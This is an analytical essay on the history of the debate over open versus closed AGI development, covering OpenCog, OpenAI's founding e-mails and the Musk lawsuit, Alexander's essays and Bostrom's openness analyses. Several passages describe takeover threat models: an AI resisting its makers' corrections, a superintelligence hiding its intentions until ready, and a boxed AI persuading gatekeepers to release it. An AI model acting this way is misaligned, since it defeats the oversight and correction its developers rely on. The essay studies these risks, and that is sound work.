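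Goertzel, who followed the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, suggested that much of it came down to how quickly the Singularity would develop. They also disagreed because Hibbard feared a competent elite that would get what it wanted, and would lose some of its advantage through publication, while Yudkowsky feared incompetent builders, who would find a published design very useful.

### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

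OpenCog grew out of software from Goertzel's company, Novamente, which founded the project jointly with the institute. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* lists the institute as a major source of funding and Novamente as a major source of staff. In January 2008 the institute funded a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. That summer Google paid 11 students from around the world to work on OpenCog and a related project, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008).

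The students did best when they could split off "summer sized chunks" that were valuable on their own. This fits Yudkowsky's view in 2001 that open source suits loosely coordinated work, but it also shows that volunteers could contribute usefully to at least some parts of an AGI project.

All the institute's applied research fell under OpenCog, according to *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, a Google Melange notice for student programmers. The notice described OpenCog as software for developing "safe and beneficial" AGI. In his 2008 paper, Hibbard credited this change in the institute to Goertzel, then its director of research, and remarked that the leadership was becoming less concentrated.

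Goertzel recalled that the relationship with the institute "diminished substantially" when Tyler Emerson handed over its leadership to Michael Vassar, and that the institute then decided OpenCog was outside its focus. He had never directed any of its research apart from OpenCog, so after a while he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. He wrote without bitterness that the institute's support had been instrumental in getting the project started. In 2012 he and Pitt described the institute as a co-founder of OpenCog that had recently come to prefer closed approaches. This is Goertzel's account of the break, and he mentioned a change of leaders and priorities rather than any particular argument about safety.

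OpenCog's code stayed public, so anyone could inspect or misuse it. Its main repository on GitHub has 28,901 recorded changes, but its maintainers now call it obsolete. By 2021 they had moved the most active parts elsewhere, and some of the remaining code did not compile. OpenCog did not produce an AGI, so its history cannot show whether an open project that came close to one would be safe.

### Goertzel on the "Scary Idea"

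In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AGI work that drew many comments from people who hoped OpenCog would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was that building an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably wipe out the human race.

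Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but he had not found the argument clearly set out anywhere, so he put it together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.
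4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He thought nobody could estimate the probability of the fourth claim without experimenting on early systems. He wrote that showing something frightening is possible does not make it likely.

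Yudkowsky's toll-bridge rule requires a designer to plan for far worse than he expects, which puts the burden of proof on the builder, but Goertzel put it on the people who wanted him to stop. He also doubted that anyone could meet Yudkowsky's standard, because physicists revise their theories, "friendliness" is hard to define precisely, and he expected any efficient general intelligence to be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, studying how they behaved, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on or pause.

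Goertzel's own fears are in tension with his support for open source. He wrote in a post that he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" than about hard takeoffs. Publishing the code makes it easier for such people to take an early AGI, even if AI advances slowly. He called this a real risk that needed hard thought, but offered no specific defence in the post.

### Nine proposals for an open project

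In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) leaned towards open development, though they did not claim to prove it was safer. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups", even saintly ones, and argued that outsiders can find specific flaws only in a design they can see. They cited Linus's law, Eric Raymond's maxim that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. They also argued that secrecy could fail if somebody subverted a secretive group's leaders or took its work by force, or if a member defected.

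They knew that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. They replied that information about many dangerous technologies was already public and terrorists made little use of it, apparently because few people with the necessary skills join such groups. They admitted that nobody knew how far this protection went. It would also weaken as a project neared completion, since running a finished program takes less skill than building one from a textbook.

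Unlike Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt expected little from governments. They thought that even after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinced the public that human-level AI was near, some countries would carry on while others negotiated. A secret AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test, and officials could not clearly tell AGI research from ordinary software. Goertzel and Pitt noted that a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on a definitive test.

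They therefore proposed nine ways to improve the odds, and said that some of these assumed open development. They did not sort the nine on that basis, so the last column below is based on how each would work.

| Proposal | What it involves | Does it need open code? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build in the capacity for ethics | Several kinds of memory, so that the AI can reason about ethics, recall similar cases and form good habits | No |
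| 2. Teach it in stages | Human teachers who set an example, with sharing before abstract justice | No |
| 3. Give it stable goals | A few top goals, from which it works out the rest | No |
| 4. Keep early self-improvement slow | An AI that wants to consult people before changing itself | No, and anyone who has the code could remove the restraint |
| 5. Link it to the "Global Brain" | Learning from people, computers and the Internet as one large system | No, but the public must be able to interact with it |
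| 6. Build consensus among people who disagree | Long discussions, whose results help to set the AI's goals | No, but the public must take part |
| 7. Create a community of AGIs | Many AIs with similar ethics, which correct any that go wrong | Open code helps, though one owner could run them all |
| 8. Advance software and ethical theory together | Theorists revise their ideas as the systems develop | Open code helps outside theorists |
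| 9. Develop AGI sooner | Start while computers and tools are still slow | No |

None of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals strictly requires a developer to publish source code. The fifth and sixth need the public to take part, but a company could arrange that while keeping its program private. Open code is most useful for the seventh and eighth, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged a problem with each. The seventh relies on a community of AGIs, which would offer no protection if one member underwent a hard takeoff and left the others behind. Under the eighth, they discussed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch over the world and block more dangerous AI until people were ready for it. They foresaw that one team might be building the Nanny while another rushed to build a self-improving AI, both using the same public code.

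The ninth proposal was to do the work now, on slow machines, so that ethical theory could keep up. But published code stays available when computers get faster, so a more careless group could later start with most of the work already done. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader praised its criticism of regulation but doubted that the proposals would work in a hard takeoff. Another noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed the ninth proposal.

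### Whether many readers make a program safer

A LessWrong commenter objected in 2010 that Linus's law describes how people find faults, but readers of an AGI's source code could also alter its goals and launch it. Even if Hibbard is right that a thousand readers find more faults than ten, publication could still make a disaster more likely, because a reader who finds a fault cannot stop another from running the program.

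Open code was common among AGI projects, according to surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries and found that most published some code. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 projects in 37 countries and found that about half published code.

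The drop from "most" to "about half" came from a wider search rather than from projects closing their code. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new method to 2017, they found 70 projects active that year instead of 45. The earlier survey had mainly missed small private companies. The open-source share was roughly the same among the 70 projects active in 2017 as among the 72 active in 2020.

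The 2020 count is imprecise about both which projects were open source and how many projects existed. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed a project as open source if any of its AGI-related code was online, so a laboratory that published one old program and kept its best work private would count the same as OpenCog. They gave every project equal weight, although the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. They also left out deep-learning groups that did not say they were trying to build AGI, and they could find only projects with some public trace.

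The surveys also did not record whether outsiders read the code or found faults in it, and the argument that many readers will find faults depends on this. Most of the projects were not active on safety. The surveys do show that the Singularity Institute could not have kept AGI research private by closing its own work, since dozens of other groups were putting code online. Baum, and later Fitzgerald and colleagues, saw this as a difficulty for governments, because anyone anywhere could take up the work.

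## The case for giving AI to everyone: OpenAI's founding and its critics

In December 2015 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. Levy (2015) interviewed both men for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* and reported that OpenAI would make its results public and its patents royalty-free. Musk and Altman wanted outsiders to have AIs of their own, whereas Hibbard and Goertzel had wanted them to be able to read the code of an advanced AI.

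### Many AIs instead of one

Altman expected OpenAI's software to surpass human intelligence eventually, but he said that everyone would be able to use it, not just Google. Musk told Levy that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and already work together to contain those who aren't. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

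Their argument has four steps. The first comes from a message Altman sent Musk in May 2015, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and the other three come from the interview.

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing very powerful AI.
2. If there is only one such AI, nothing can counteract it when it goes wrong or when Dr. Evil gets hold of it.
3. If many people have AIs of similar power, the well-meaning majority can restrain the others.
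4. Therefore a developer should spread the technology as widely as possible.

Altman's argument depends on people being able to run a program, not on their reading its code to find faults, as Linus's law does. A company could let everyone use an AI without showing anyone how it works, which would satisfy Altman's argument but not Hibbard's. If it instead published all the code for a program that only its own computers were large enough to run, it would satisfy Hibbard's argument but not Altman's.

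The third step is the weakest, because it assumes the AIs stay roughly equal. Altman told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their versions. Google could therefore have taken everything OpenAI published, added private improvements, and run the result on far more computers than anyone else had.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" within a week of OpenAI's founding. It opens with an imaginary history in which the elites of 1920 worry that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but everybody is dead within a week. In the story, a careless household can cause the disaster without meaning any harm,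 and owning a bomb does not protect anyone else from that mistake.

For Alexander, whether AI resembled this bomb depended on two claims. One was that a hard takeoff is likely. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann Hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. He pointed out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He thought human brains differed from chimpanzee brains mainly in size, with no major new mechanism. If so, researchers with a cow-level AI might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

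This comparison is suggestive, but its last step, from spears to nuclear weapons, shows what accumulated knowledge can do, because people's brains stayed much the same. An AI might also need time to accumulate knowledge.

In a hard takeoff, Altman's many AIs would never get a chance to restrain each other. Slate Star Codex argues that very little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody "has" the AIs at all.

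Alexander also claimed that a safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one. Computers do what people tell them to do, which is often not what people meant. Google Maps has a simple task and tens of millions of daily testers, but it occasionally sends a driver towards a cliff, and Google then patches it. An AI more intelligent than its makers might resist the patch, even if it understood their mistake. Alexander compared this to aliens announcing that they created humanity, meant people to eat their children, and would now like to correct the error.

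Tests on a weaker version would be of limited help, because a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble than a cow-level one. Testing could take years, so his Dr. Good needs the head start that publishing would eliminate.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI moved gradually from below human level to above it. He expected that path to produce many AIs of roughly equal ability, which people could adjust until they cooperated, and it would then be reasonable to worry about who controlled them. Even so, he thought the plan's benefits would be modest. Microsoft had once seemed likely to dominate computing permanently, but competitors overtook it, and a government could regulate or break up a company that grew too strong. An AI could defeat the government only if it became powerful too quickly for anyone to respond. In that case, a fast takeoff, he thought nobody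 should be sharing the research.

The dilemma holds only if governments remain willing and able to act against the owners of AI. A company that slowly grew rich through AI might gain influence over its regulators long before it could defeat an army. Alexander's deeper reason was that he thought extinction would be far worse than rule by a corporation. That ranking is hard to dispute, but his conclusion also depends on how likely each outcome is, and he gave no probabilities.

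He ended by hoping that OpenAI had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

### What the founders told each other

Altman and Musk had discussed limits on openness before the launch. In June 2015 Altman proposed an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source and which not, and Musk answered, "Agree on all". On 20 November Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Three weeks later he made a broader promise in public, telling Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

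On 2 January 2016 Musk received an e-mail that linked to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", presumably Demis Hassabis, the head of Google-owned DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders wanted to beat to AGI. Musk forwarded the e-mail to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied the same day.

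Sutskever restated Alexander's argument without disputing it. If there was a hard takeoff, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

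By reading "open" this way, OpenAI gave up most of the argument Altman had made to Levy. People who receive the benefits of somebody else's AI cannot use it to restrain its owner, or anyone else the owner does not want restrained.

Sutskever's plan also assumed that OpenAI would notice when it was getting close to building AI, and that what it had published by then would not matter much. The second assumption fits badly with a message he sent in February, which said that AI could not yet be built because researchers lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters were less important. If ideas were the main thing missing, publishing them early would give a careless rival what it needed.

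The founders did not treat this reservation as a secret. In March 2016 another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted answers for a fact checker at the magazine *Wired*. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that OpenAI might later decide not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In April 2018 OpenAI made the reservation official in its Charter, a public statement of principles. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It did not specify how dangerous a result would have to be for OpenAI to withhold it. It first had to decide this in public less than a year later, with GPT-2.

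### What the lawsuit settled

The January 2016 exchange became public because Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued it in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March by publishing some of his old e-mails, including the "Yup", as evidence that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Many more messages came out during the case.

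The legal question was whether the founders' messages and Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to the purposes for which he gave. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called this "a toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial. She said at a hearing that there was "plenty of evidence" of assurances about the non-profit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). On open source, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports only that she found the evidence unclear and recorded Musk's claim that he had made open source a condition of his gifts.

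At the trial that spring, Musk testified that he had wanted an "open-source non-profit", the opposite of Google, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

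No court has therefore decided whether the founders were obliged to be open. The messages are better evidence than the verdict. They show that Musk agreed to selective release six months before OpenAI existed and again three weeks after its launch. But they don't excuse the interview with Levy, where the public, including the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, heard a promise without the exceptions.

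### Hibbard on computing power

Critics outside OpenAI did not know about these messages and continued to debate Altman's public promise. In March, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He still favoured open source, and he thought a fast takeoff unlikely because the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had. The winner of the race would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, so neither the resources nor the efficiency could grow explosively. He also repeated his 2008 argument that an AI has to learn by interacting with the world.

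Hibbard also answered Alexander's point about adding a zero to the number of neurons. Mammal brains differ ten-thousandfold in volume, but a signal needs about the same small number of steps to get from one part of the network to another, because larger brains give each neuron more connections. If AI works in a similar way, multiplying the neurons by ten requires far more than ten times the connections.

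Hibbard did not think that Dr. Amoral could hide a project of this size. Its use of resources would reveal it, and governments could stop it if public opinion was strongly against secret AI. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He recalled that Volkswagen had used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did.

But Hibbard also rejected the future that Altman wanted and that Alexander expected from a slow takeoff. He predicted a few large AIs instead of many equal ones, because a more intelligent AI would earn more money, which its owner would spend on making it even more intelligent. He most feared that such AIs would quietly manipulate people in conversation, on behalf of advertisers and politicians. He wanted openness so that the public could oversee these few systems.

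OpenAI soon came to agree with him about resources. It wrote in 2024 that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing, costing billions of dollars a year. This weakens Alexander's and Altman's cases equally, because without the hardware a stranger who downloads a design cannot start a takeoff and ordinary people cannot run it. Both cases regain some force when a developer releases a trained model's weights, because running the model costs far less than training it.

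### The objection that OpenAI started a race

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 LessWrong post, raised an objection that would apply even if OpenAI published nothing. DeepMind had held a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work. With a close rival, each laboratory had a reason to skip safety steps for fear that the other would finish first. By publishing its results, OpenAI would create still more rivals, some less concerned about safety.

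The writer thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case sharing the research was a public good, but OpenAI was diverting money and talent from groups that worked on alignment. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever, in return for a board seat. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two similar organisations combined.

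One reader, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, replied that models at the time struggled with fairly simple language tasks and needed constant engineering. He expected researchers to be much more careful once they got closer, which Sutskever had also been counting on.

The founders' e-mails support part of the objection. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and asked Musk's permission to raise everyone's pay. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The two laboratories were clearly competing for staff from the first day, but none of these e-mails shows either laboratory dropping a safety check.

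### The evidence on takeoff speed in 2026

Alexander, Sutskever and the 2017 post all tied the danger of openness mainly to a hard takeoff. In 2015 they could argue about such a takeoff only by analogy. Some measurements now exist because AI systems do part of the work of improving AI.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop that a takeoff would need, in which better algorithms make an AI more capable and a more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. In the model, progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power if three quantities multiply to more than one. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

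| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of algorithms, relative to growth in research effort | About 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
| Extra research effort from an AI that scores one point higher | Unknown |
| Points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient | About 6.5 |

The product exceeds one if the unknown quantity is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

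Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

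The engineers were judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below 15%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the return is rising. They also admit they have almost no direct evidence on the quantity that matters most.

Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, expects faster change. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8%.

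Clark's forecast and the 9% estimate are compatible. An AI might build its successor unaided and still find each improvement harder than the last, or have to wait for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that recent algorithms work best at very large scale, so even a much better algorithm might achieve little until somebody had the hardware to take advantage of it. Hibbard's case against a fast takeoff has held up fairly well so far.

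Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be far slower than the one in Alexander's example, where AI goes from the intelligence of a cow in January to superintelligence in February. Progress might speed up only a little each year. The current evidence therefore counts against a hard takeoff under present conditions, but it does not rule one out later, when AI does more of the research.

### What Alexander kept and what he changed

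Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, just after a large group of technology companies signed a letter supporting open model weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he had objected to OpenAI's original plan because he did not yet know how much computing and training AI would need. He had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. He now thought outsiders could use a published model but not improve on it.

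He still believed that no developer can make a published model permanently safe. Anyone can download the weights and retrain the model to hack, however carefully its maker trained it not to. This is consistent with his other point, because redirecting a model's existing abilities takes far fewer resources than giving it new ones.

But he no longer wanted to prevent publication and described himself as neutral. The best closed models had been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If companies learned to make their own models safe, they would have those six months to prepare for dangerous open ones. He also took the founders' original worry more seriously than he had in 2015, when he was fairly relaxed about Google taking over the world. He now wrote that open weights might determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

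He worried more about criminals, and expected open models to help hackers and possibly terrorists. But he preferred to wait. He thought governments would act as soon as an attack did visible damage, and that campaigning for a ban before then would fail and use up political goodwill. He wanted to save that goodwill for preventing an AI takeover, where waiting for a warning would not work because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

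The plan requires a first attack that is bad enough to alarm a government but small enough to survive. Alexander acknowledged that bioterrorism might not provide one. Attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be none between when AI makes an attack twice as deadly and when it makes one a thousand times as deadly. He was relying on the hackers to get everyone's attention first.

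## The case for deciding item by item: Bostrom and the 2018 report on malicious use

Bostrom preferred to ask separately about openness in source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because openness about one may help where openness about another does harm. An AI laboratory can publish its safety methods while keeping its source code private, or publish its code without revealing how it plans to use it. Bostrom thought a single choice between "open" and "closed" hid such differences.

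### Information hazards

Five years before he wrote about openness in AI, Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He named more than 30 kinds, including film spoilers. Six of them fit AI research well. The examples in the third column are Bostrom's, and the last column applies each kind to AI.

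| Hazard | Source of the harm | Bostrom's example | A parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | The weights of a trained model |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb | The principle behind a working seed AI |
| Attention | New interest in something already public | Public worry about viral weapons, which shows an attacker where to look | A warning that singles out the most dangerous published method |
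| Enemy | Knowledge that reaches someone hostile | Spies who obtain the blueprints of a new weapon | A hostile government that copies a laboratory's program |
| Competitiveness | Knowledge that reaches a rival, who need not intend any harm | A firm that hires away a competitor's employees | A company that adds private improvements to a rival's published work |
| Development | Progress in a whole field | The basic physics that led to the atomic bomb | Basic research that brings AGI closer |

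A developer can avoid a data hazard by withholding a file, but ideas are harder to keep secret. Bostrom noted that just showing that something is possible can encourage others to replicate it. If a laboratory announces a result but withholds the method, its rivals still learn that a method exists.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

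Bostrom also described an "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the danger comes from a program's own intelligence rather than from any machinery attached to it. For example, a superintelligence that could communicate only by text might persuade its human gatekeepers to let it out. He did not count this as an information hazard in itself, but the research that leads to such a program belongs under development hazards, along with the physics that led to the atomic bomb.

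Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to dangerous information is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because knowledge brings such large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers. Where a hazard does call for action, a society can, without bans or secrecy, spend less on discovering that kind of information.

### Openness in the short term

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom (2016) examined whether more openness in AI would be good for the world. The journal version appeared in *Global Policy* in 2017. He thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments. In both versions he wrote that openness has several dimensions and that each is a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratories could have gone further, for example by installing webcams and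 microphones so that outsiders could follow their meetings.

For the short term, Bostrom asked whether openness speeds up AI and whether faster AI is desirable. Releasing existing code lets more people use it at almost no cost, since one person's use of a program doesn't prevent anyone else's. He expected this benefit to be small because so much AI research was already public.

Given enough time for new research, openness also affects who funds it. A company that cannot keep an idea to itself may have less reason to look for one, though some rewards remain. A mining company profits from inventing a way to reach its own difficult ore, even if competitors copy the technique. Publishing also helps with recruitment, as Sutskever had told Musk, because researchers want to show future employers what they can do.

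Bostrom therefore distinguished between a rule that makes everyone more open and a decision by one laboratory to be more open than its commercial interests would suggest. The rule might reduce research spending, and he could not tell whether it would speed up progress or slow it down. The single laboratory's decision would more plausibly speed up progress, especially if the laboratory worked on theory, but even that was uncertain. He cited an economic model in which, under some conditions, a philanthropist who gives research away drives out so much commercial research that growth falls.

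Bostrom thought faster AI progress was good on balance in the near term. For instance, self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths that were occurring each year. He thought publishing code for autonomous weapons would be undesirable, but he knew of nobody who proposed it. Basic AI research is harder to classify as beneficial or harmful, because the same learning algorithm can serve many purposes.

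Bostrom treated job losses as an ordinary harm of automation, which had greatly burdened many people during the Industrial Revolution and later made humanity much richer. He limited the comparison to the near and medium term. His view is a reasonable guess about AI that replaces some kinds of work, but it would not apply to the machines Hibbard expected, which would do every job better than people.

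### Openness when AI becomes very powerful

For the long term, Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems. One was alignment, which he called the control problem. The other, which he called the political problem, was how to get the owners of an advanced AI to use it for the common good.

More openness would probably bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would probably share much of their work anyway, so extra openness would mainly help everyone else. But a superintelligence that arrived early might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Bostrom thought all these effects were fairly weak, because a little more openness would not much change when advanced AI arrived.

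He gave much more weight to the effect on competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, laboratories differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. The leader then loses the head start that Alexander's Dr. Good relied on. If its controls take another six months to build and test after the AI works, a less careful competitor will probably overtake it. The leader could also be overtaken if a safety measure made its AI run a hundred times slower. Bostrom and two colleagues had built a mathematical model of such a race.

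A close race helps with the political problem in the way Musk and Altman claimed, because one developer is less likely to keep all the benefits. But Bostrom feared that it would also make a "singleton" less likely, his word for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level, which could be democratic or tyrannical. Some future technology might make destruction cheap and protection very expensive. In a world of many independent powers, somebody would eventually use that technology, by accident or on purpose, but a singleton could prevent this. A person might therefore fear a small group taking over the world and still want the world to be able to act as one.

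Openness could even improve a small group's chances. Bostrom illustrated this in a note with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share their results has found a particular idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have found them all.

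For example, if *ry* is 0.1, everybody works in secret and the AI needs five ideas, a group of ten is about 13,000 times as likely to finish as one researcher. If four of the ideas are public and only one is missing, the group is less than seven times as likely. Publication therefore helps the lone researcher enormously, provided that ideas are what everyone lacks. If computing power is scarcer, publishing the ideas gives more influence to governments and rich companies. Bostrom did not know whether ideas or computing power would be the bottleneck.

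He was also unconvinced that many AIs would keep each other under control, as Altman had told Levy they would. Competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that lived alongside them. If everybody builds on the same published code, all the AIs may share the same flaw, and none would be a safeguard against the others. Even very simple programs can fail when they interact unexpectedly, as in the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the American stock market. If having several AIs did help, one developer could build them all and match them evenly, although it would have little incentive to give any of them goals that conflicted with its own.

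The possibility of a shared flaw is a serious problem for Altman's argument, because the problem gets worse as more people use the same software. It would matter less if people substantially changed their copies.

Bostrom saw a safety benefit in letting outsiders take part. Developers get constant feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders could correct this, and they might also care more about the public good because they have less to gain from a powerful product. They need access to advanced systems to do this well, which is one reason Bostrom did not favour complete secrecy.

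### Whether to count only people alive now

Bostrom's assessment depended partly on whether one gives priority to people alive today or equal weight to everyone who may ever live.

Almost 1% of the human population dies each year. On the greatly simplified assumption that a safe superintelligence would end these deaths, bringing it forward by one year would save about 1% of the people now alive. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would kill the same number of them on average. Somebody who counts only the living could accept that added risk to get superintelligence a year sooner, but somebody who counts future generations equally could not. Extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, while a year's delay would prevent hardly any of them.

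People alive today might also prefer a close race, because the benefits would probably be spread more widely. Bostrom reasoned that a future civilisation might be so rich that a small share of its wealth would be nearly as good for one person as a large share, so each person would care most about getting some share at all.

Bostrom thought that if all generations count equally, the main question is how openness affects existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. He concluded that a closer race was bad on that view, for both control and politics. But counting only people alive today does not automatically favour openness either, since a badly controlled AI would kill them too. Advanced AI would have to arrive much sooner to compensate for that risk, and he expected openness to speed up its arrival only modestly.

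### A separate answer for each form of openness

Bostrom did not combine these considerations into one score, and he called his conclusions tentative. He was more definite about particular forms of openness.

| What a developer is open about | Expected effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the short term, probably harmful near the arrival of advanced AI | More people can use the techniques, but a leading project finds it harder to slow down |
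| Data | Much like code, though often less important for research | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders contribute work and independent judgement |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely shared aims gain support, and rivals have more reason to trust them |

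The answer for science and code also depends on timing. If advanced AI is decades away, anything published now will probably have spread by then anyway, so a laboratory could publish early and become secretive later. Sutskever had proposed the same thing to Musk in January 2016. Bostrom pointed out that this would sacrifice one of the main reasons for being open, because a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. He also noted that closing an open project may be harder than opening a closed one, in which case starting out open has a hidden disadvantage.

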